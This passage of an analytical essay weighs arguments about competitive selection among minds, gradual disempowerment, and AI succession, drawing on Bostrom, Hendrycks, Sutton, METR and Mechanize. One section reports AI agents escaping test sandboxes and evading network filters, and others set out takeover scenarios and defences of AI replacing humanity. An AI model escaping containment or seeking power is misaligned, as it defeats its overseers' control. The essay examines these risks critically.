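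Finite resources, however, would eventually stop the total population from growing. If this happens in year 471 and the rivals keep the same relative advantage, they can grow only at the expense of the eudaemonic agents, whose numbers fall by more than 98 per cent over the next five centuries. Settling space would only postpone the limit, because even at the speed of light the volume settlers can reach grows with the cube of time, and exponential population growth eventually outpaces that. Bostrom thinks even secure survival as a tiny minority would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives.

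### Changing what is fit

Bostrom thinks the rivals' greater fitness gives us no more reason to welcome their victory than we would have to welcome a plague that killed every mammal. One way to prevent their victory would be to stop dangerous variants from arising. Software can check every copy of an upload against the original, so random mutation need not be a problem. But minds also change as they learn, acquire new abilities or exchange modules, and only a society that banned all experimentation could rule out unwelcome results. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

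Bostrom therefore proposes changing which traits are fit. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that these minds keep a niche in which they do best. Useful machines without consciousness could remain, provided they did not take over that niche. The proposal makes sense because his dystopias are cases of orthoselection, and taxes can change what selection favours. Taxes would be useless if an inner drive were directing evolution.

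Bostrom doubts that private spending would be enough. Powerful rivals could rob eudaemonic agents or lobby for laws that favour themselves, and the agents' own values could drift. The survival of worthwhile lives in the far future is also a public good. A million people may all want it, but each can see that their own contribution makes almost no difference, so they spend their money on other things.

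A single country could not solve the problem either. If it gave up a third of its 3 per cent growth to support eudaemonic life, it would grow at 2 per cent and its rivals would overtake it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or a moral code strong enough to enforce itself.

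Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the dystopias are unlikely, not that they are the likely outcome. He also does not infer that people should start building a singleton now, since an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that such a regime might last because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone and its rulers would see no better way of life abroad.

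Bostrom himself relies on a trend when he writes that political integration has increased over history and that, if this continues, "the logical culmination is a singleton". By his own standard, that record is weak evidence about the future, and Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

### Whether good values have to lose

Bostrom's argument assumes that eudaemonic agents are less efficient than their rivals. Assadi credits Carl Shulman (2012) with an early reply, which Christiano (2013) developed in *Why might the future be good?* Agents that care about the far future have as much reason to gather resources now as agents that care only about expansion, so they can compete just as hard and spend their gains later. If the eudaemonic agents in the earlier example reinvested everything and grew by 3 per cent like their rivals, they would remain 99 per cent of the population.

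Space settlement shows how small the competitive disadvantage of valuing happiness could be. Suppose two civilisations send self-copying probes to distant galaxies, and one of them wants to fill those galaxies with happy lives. Every probe must already carry a vast store of technical data, so an instruction to create happy lives later adds almost nothing. If it slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year over a journey of ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe puts sufficiently distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the probes cannot travel far enough for the delay to become large.

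Christiano describes two ways the future might turn out well. People who want good lives for themselves may bargain their way to a good world, or altruists may use their influence to create one. He expects altruism to matter more over time, because selection among agents that plan far ahead favours patience rather than selfishness. Unlike humans, who pass on their values to their children unreliably, machines might copy theirs exactly.

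The reply works for values that an agent can set aside until later, but consciousness may not be one of them. If consciousness takes a lot of resources, patient agents would have to do without it during the race and rely on unconscious successors to restore it. A long race would also leave everyone in it with something like Bostrom's world of endless work. Agents that stop competing in order to enjoy their winnings must also be able to defend them, and Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence.

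### Alternatives to a singleton

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, though such a future could still be good. The spread of farming is a historical example, since farmers could feed more people from the same land and so displaced hunter-gatherers, despite the decline in health that Mark Cohen described.

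A world government could prevent an evolutionary future, but so could strong coordination between separate powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a power could ignore its competitors. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Governments likewise agreed to limit the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, without a world state to compel them. The Andaman Islands had a defensive advantage because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them, which is partly why people there remained hunter-gatherers.

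Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include stable alliances and shared moral codes, so coordination strong enough to last would count as one. A lasting advantage of defence over attack is the real exception to his conclusion, because it would let many independent powers live as they liked.

Assadi uses the three safeguards to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that humanity does not die out first. If such a future is unavoidable when all three are absent, its probability is at least the chance that there is no world government, times the chance that coordination then fails too, times the chance that defence fails as well. Assadi recommends no particular numbers, but someone who puts each chance at 70 per cent gets 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. Dismissing the danger takes a lot of confidence in the safeguards, since bringing the bound below 1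 per cent with equal figures means thinking each one almost 80 per cent likely to appear even if the others had not.

### Whether AI undergoes Darwinian selection

Bostrom wrote mostly about uploads, but in 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection already acts on AI systems. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits spread better than others. AI models differ, new ones inherit features from old ones, and companies keep the models that succeed. Since natural selection tends to favour selfishness, Hendrycks expects competition to produce deceptive and power-seeking machines.

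Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets these conditions but reply that the conditions are minimal. In typical natural selection, small and undirected variations arise, offspring inherit them from one or two parents, and nobody chooses which survive. AI engineers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from competitors and decide what to keep, which is closer to domestication. Dogs also vary and inherit traits, and some leave more puppies than others, but breeders have selected most of them for friendliness. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that commercial competition can favour safety, as it did in aviation, where an airline that neglects safety risks losing its customers. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make superintelligent machines very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing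 without human supervision.

Their reply is a stronger objection to Hendrycks than to Bostrom. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers are not selfish, and customers could produce them by deliberately choosing the most efficient modules. Domestication serves breeders but can harm the animals. For example, many pugs struggle to breathe because people bred them for flat faces. Customers can reward airlines for safety because they find out about crashes, but nobody can yet tell whether software is conscious, so customers would find it hard to reward a firm for keeping it conscious.

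### From lost value to lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument with much the same structure as Bostrom's 2004 paper, though it cites only his related work from 2002 and 2014. Competition pushes people aside without anyone intending it, and those who resist lose out to those who do not. But this scenario starts with ordinary AI gradually replacing workers, officials and artists, so that humans lose their influence. It does not require uploads or a loss of consciousness.

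"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of America's national income, and what they buy shapes what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a harmful ideology needs living followers. If AI can fill all these roles, institutions can prosper while people do badly. Oil states are some evidence for this, since governments that live on oil revenue rather than taxes tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, although it also still taxes its citizens heavily.

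Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. This closely matches Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted. The remedies differ more, since Kulveit and colleagues do not call for a singleton. They suggest measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and coordinating internationally, but they expect direct limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps because firms and states will have strong incentives to evade them. They also warn that a state that hands out the wealth AI creates gains power over the people who depend on it, and a singleton would have that power over everyone.

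Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path whatever people choose. In the scenarios he criticises, feedback only makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects the mere prospect of advanced AI to provoke political conflict that could slow or redirect its development.

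The charge is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene. They ask why people would not notice the danger and organise against it. They answer that companies enriched by AI can use their money to sway politics and culture, and that automated security forces could put down protests that human police or soldiers might have refused to suppress. If they are right, opposition has a much better chance while governments still rely on human police and soldiers.

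## Whether AI succession is inevitable, and whether that would make it good

Some advocates of advanced AI openly defend the technological determinism that Jedlička criticises. They expect AI succession, in which AI replaces humans as the holder of power and resources, and a few look forward to it. The most eminent is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He shared the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards.

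### Sutton's argument for succession

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued from four premises that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. His premises were that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

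Humanity has no common authority, but it may not need one to prevent succession. Countries that agree about little else phased out CFCs. Training the most capable models takes computing power that few companies can afford, so for now an agreement would have to bind only a handful of firms and governments. The lack of central control is also partly Sutton's own recommendation, since his lecture abstract *The future of AI* urges people to avoid centralised control "based on fear/safety" and to seek decentralised cooperation instead. People who disagree with him could try to build the authority he says is missing.

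Sutton's claim about understanding is stronger than his conclusion requires. Engineers train large language models by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and they cannot fully explain how the models work. Sutton thinks such models are a dead end because they imitate what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Whether or not he is right, machines could take over without anyone understanding them, which would be more worrying.

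Intelligence is clearly linked to power across species, since the survival of chimpanzees now depends on human decisions. The link is loose among humans. Few heads of government are the cleverest people in their countries, and an institute full of brilliant scientists still depends on its funders. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a very intelligent machine will be good at acquiring resources, but who benefits depends on whose goals it pursues. If it reliably works for its owners, they become powerful. AI succession follows only if machines pursue their own goals, or if people gradually lose control as "Gradual Disempowerment" describes.

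Sutton calls his four premises "clear and sure to happen", but if each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent. His conclusion also includes augmented humans, so his prediction would come true even if people with improved brains stayed in charge.

### How fast machines could overtake us

Machines surpassed humans in some fields years ago. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and its successor AlphaZero was stronger. It is harder to say how quickly machines could surpass humans in general intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has shown that it will then improve itself until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

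If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates of a singularity therefore assume something faster, usually hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

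Thorstad objects that rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware about every two years, but only by putting vastly more people and money into research as it became eighteen times less productive.

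The most important recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

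The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Scores on Anthropic's main index of benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

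Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what it would take to double the pace of AI progress, which comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so ten times the labour produces less than ten times the discoveries. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates that about ten times as much is needed. Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as twelve in informal polls,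 but METR put little weight on these because people had answered without much thought, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Cotra's reasoning includes the diminishing returns that Thorstad emphasises, and a simple example shows where they could disagree. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the labour available for research, which speeds up discovery by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If the next doubling is 1.2 times as hard as the last, it arrives sooner, because progress is about 18 per cent faster overall. If it is 1.6 times as hard, progress is about 12 per cent slower. Chipmakers had to hire more people to make up for declining productivity, whereas AI could supply the extra researchers itself. A year of doubled progress suggests that diminishing returns have not yet prevented acceleration.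 A singularity would require many more doublings, and nobody knows how hard the later ones will be.

Sutton's argument does not depend on a singularity, since it would hold even if machines took a century to overtake us. Speed matters because it affects how long people have to respond, and warnings may come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

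### Whether technology follows a fixed path

Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the entire economy, argued in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives will lead humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. Its examples include the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Mechanize compares such cases with the camera-like eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, an example Conway Morris also used. The evidence has the same weakness as his, because it leaves out whatever only one society invented.

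In *Technocalvinism*, Drago gives some of the missing cases. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Incas used llamas to carry goods but not to pull wagons. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Mexico has wheels today because Europeans brought them, which shows only that useful inventions spread. Drago adds that if determinists can accept any delay, no evidence could count against their theory. His examples are less reassuring about AI, because rival laboratories read the same research and copy one another within months.

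Mechanize combines two ideas that biologists of the 1890s treated as rivals. It describes a "tech tree" that inventors discover rather than create, which resembles Eimer's belief that variation offers only a few forms in a fixed order. Its appeal to economic incentives resembles orthoselection, since firms that automate more cheaply displace the others. The argument from incentives is more convincing, but governments can change incentives, as Bostrom proposed to do with taxes and subsidies. The comparison with Eimer is also limited, because Mechanize places its constraints in physics and economics rather than inside an organism, and because inventors, unlike mutations, have purposes.

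Drago's best example of steering technology is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while both were expensive, manufacturers learned to make the equipment cheaply, and the cost of solar electricity fell by more than 80 per cent in the 2010s. Mechanize accepts that people can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, but argues that they can't restrict one with a unique and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. The record on nuclear weapons is mixed. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, only nine countries have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945, but no major power has given them up.

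Drago therefore wants developers to build AI that helps people work, as an alternative to full automation. He expects workers to pay well for it, but only while they still have wages. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a good player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but now the human adds almost nothing.

*Human agency at stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises another reply to Mechanize. The reply starts from the idea that history follows a power law, in which very large events are rare but still common enough to matter as much as all the small ones. For example, if wars ten times as deadly are a tenth as frequent, each tenfold range of size accounts for the same number of deaths. A large event can also have a trivial cause. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped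 beside the man who then shot the archduke. History could therefore obey physical laws throughout and still turn out very differently. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has only one possible future. It gives less support to the hope that people can choose which future happens, because they would have to foresee the effects of a small cause to use it deliberately.

### Pausing while others race

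In late September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had exploited a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company abandoned that training run. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a statement by OpenAI's head of safety systems quoted in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI had already halted training once that summer after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) described in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

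So a leading company can stop, even in the middle of a race. But OpenAI said the halt would last only until it was confident it had additional safeguards. And Mechanize had never denied that people can delay a technology. A halt long enough to let a competitor take the lead would be a much harder test.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. Anthropic also suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. But a company that would like everyone to slow down may still prefer racing to stopping alone. Governments face the same problem. President Trump agreed with President Xi that week to share information about AI dangers, but refused to start "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China.

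Jan Kulveit, lead author on "Gradual Disempowerment", argues that Mechanize ignores the possibility of better coordination. Humanity does not act as one agent today, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate collective action, which could let a civilisation choose which technologies to develop. A reader of his post called this wishful thinking, writing that such a change might take 100 to 500 years, while AI poses a problem for the next 10 to 50. METR's findings strengthen that objection. Kulveit's argument also extrapolates from a trend, as Mechanize's does. But to rebut Mechanize's claim of inevitability, he only has to show that coordination might succeed.

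Even when an outcome is unavoidable, people can still have important choices about how it happens. Another reader compared the situation to a car travelling at 60 miles an hour, which can stop because the driver brakes gently or because it hits a wall.

### From inevitable to good

Sutton encourages people to feel positive about succession with an argument separate from his four premises. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things create designed beings. Humans can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but Sutton expects designers to understand the minds they build, and therefore to be able to change them in different ways and at different speeds.

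This story is closer to orthogenesis than anything in Sutton's argument about competition and power, although it resembles Teilhard's version more than Eimer's. Sutton proposes no inner force, but he arranges the past as a series of steps towards us and our machines. Astronomers have found no life beyond Earth, and a historian of the universe who cared about black holes would choose different stages. Sutton's lecture abstract goes further. It calls AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development and says people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

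Even if AI succession were inevitable, that would not be a reason to be proud of it. The ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, and people don't have to be pleased about that either. If succession were certain, trying to prevent it would be pointless, but people could still regret it and try to make it less harmful. Sutton accepts part of this argument, having told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and that whether we see AIs as our offspring or as something alien seems to be our choice.

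Patel accepted all four premises but objected that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, yet people who knew that the next generation would be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power to it. He argued that someone in Russia in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. Sutton replied that the present state of the world is "pretty bad" and that most people have never had much influence over it. He also thinks it presumptuous to insist that the future go our way. These are reasons to be open to change, but they do not favour one change over another. Patel then suggested treating AI like children. Parents should not plan their children's lives in detail, but they can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that any values are universal but did not object to teaching general principles. He added that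 change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability because consent means little if the change will happen anyway.

Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Sutton making the comparison with children more boldly, asking whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did wrong. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying there is nothing "sacred about human DNA". Most parents would reject the button, but they know that children usually come to care about other people and that one bad child cannot exterminate everyone.

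Mechanize also claims that full automation would be desirable. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a blogger with determinist leanings, complains that the essay covers this in only a paragraph and a half and offers no evidence. Matthew Barnett, a Mechanize co-founder, defended the claim at more length in an exchange with Kulveit. He argued that faster AI development would bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives, and that an AI takeover would probably be good, or at least neutral, if people handed over power peacefully through law and trade. He expects so much wealth that welfare, dividends, family support and charity could easily provide for everyone.

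The medical argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75 per cent risk of killing all eight billion people alive. A one-year pause that cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would therefore save lives overall. Barnett believes a pause would barely reduce the risk, so the disagreement is mainly about what developers and governments would achieve with the extra time.

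Barnett's emphasis on peaceful transfer raises the same problem as Sutton's wish for voluntary change. According to Mechanize, any country that rejects AI will quickly fall far behind. If no country can refuse without falling behind, a transfer of power may be peaceful without being voluntary.

### The appeal of successionism

By 2026 these views had a name and some press attention. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called for a new humanism to oppose the "AI successionists". A newsletter version, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, traces the movement from effective accelerationism, which in Guillaume Verdon's words has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", to a recent symposium in New York. It notes that the investor Marc Andreessen named the movement's thinkers among his "patron saints" and that Garry Tan,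 who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. These connections are weak evidence that either man wants AI to replace humanity, since effective accelerationism also appeals to people who only want faster growth.

Successionists need some standard by which the new beings would be better than us. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong post, rejects any standard that simply maximises a quantity such as entropy, because a uniform cloud of gas might then count as the best possible world. The commenter can imagine people preferring a particular AI because it is compassionate, intelligent and poetic. People could discuss that standard, but it would apply equally whether succession was inevitable or easy to prevent. It also doesn't address Bostrom's worry, since a machine might write moving poems without feeling anything.

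Kulveit suspects that people who have staked their careers, money and status on replacing human labour will try hard not to notice that they have a choice. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) he argued more generally that ideas presenting humanity's replacement as heroic or unavoidable spread because they relieve the discomfort of thinking about AI's dangers. One reader objected that Mechanize's founders had held similar views long before they started the company. Kulveit pointed to a 2023 comment in which Barnett called a gradual loss of human control "very bad". Barnett answered that he had worded it poorly and objected mainly to violent takeovers.

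Even if Kulveit is right about their motives, the successionists could still be right about AI. People who work for vaccine manufacturers have a financial interest in believing that vaccines save lives, and vaccines do save lives. Humans also have an interest in believing that nothing should replace them.
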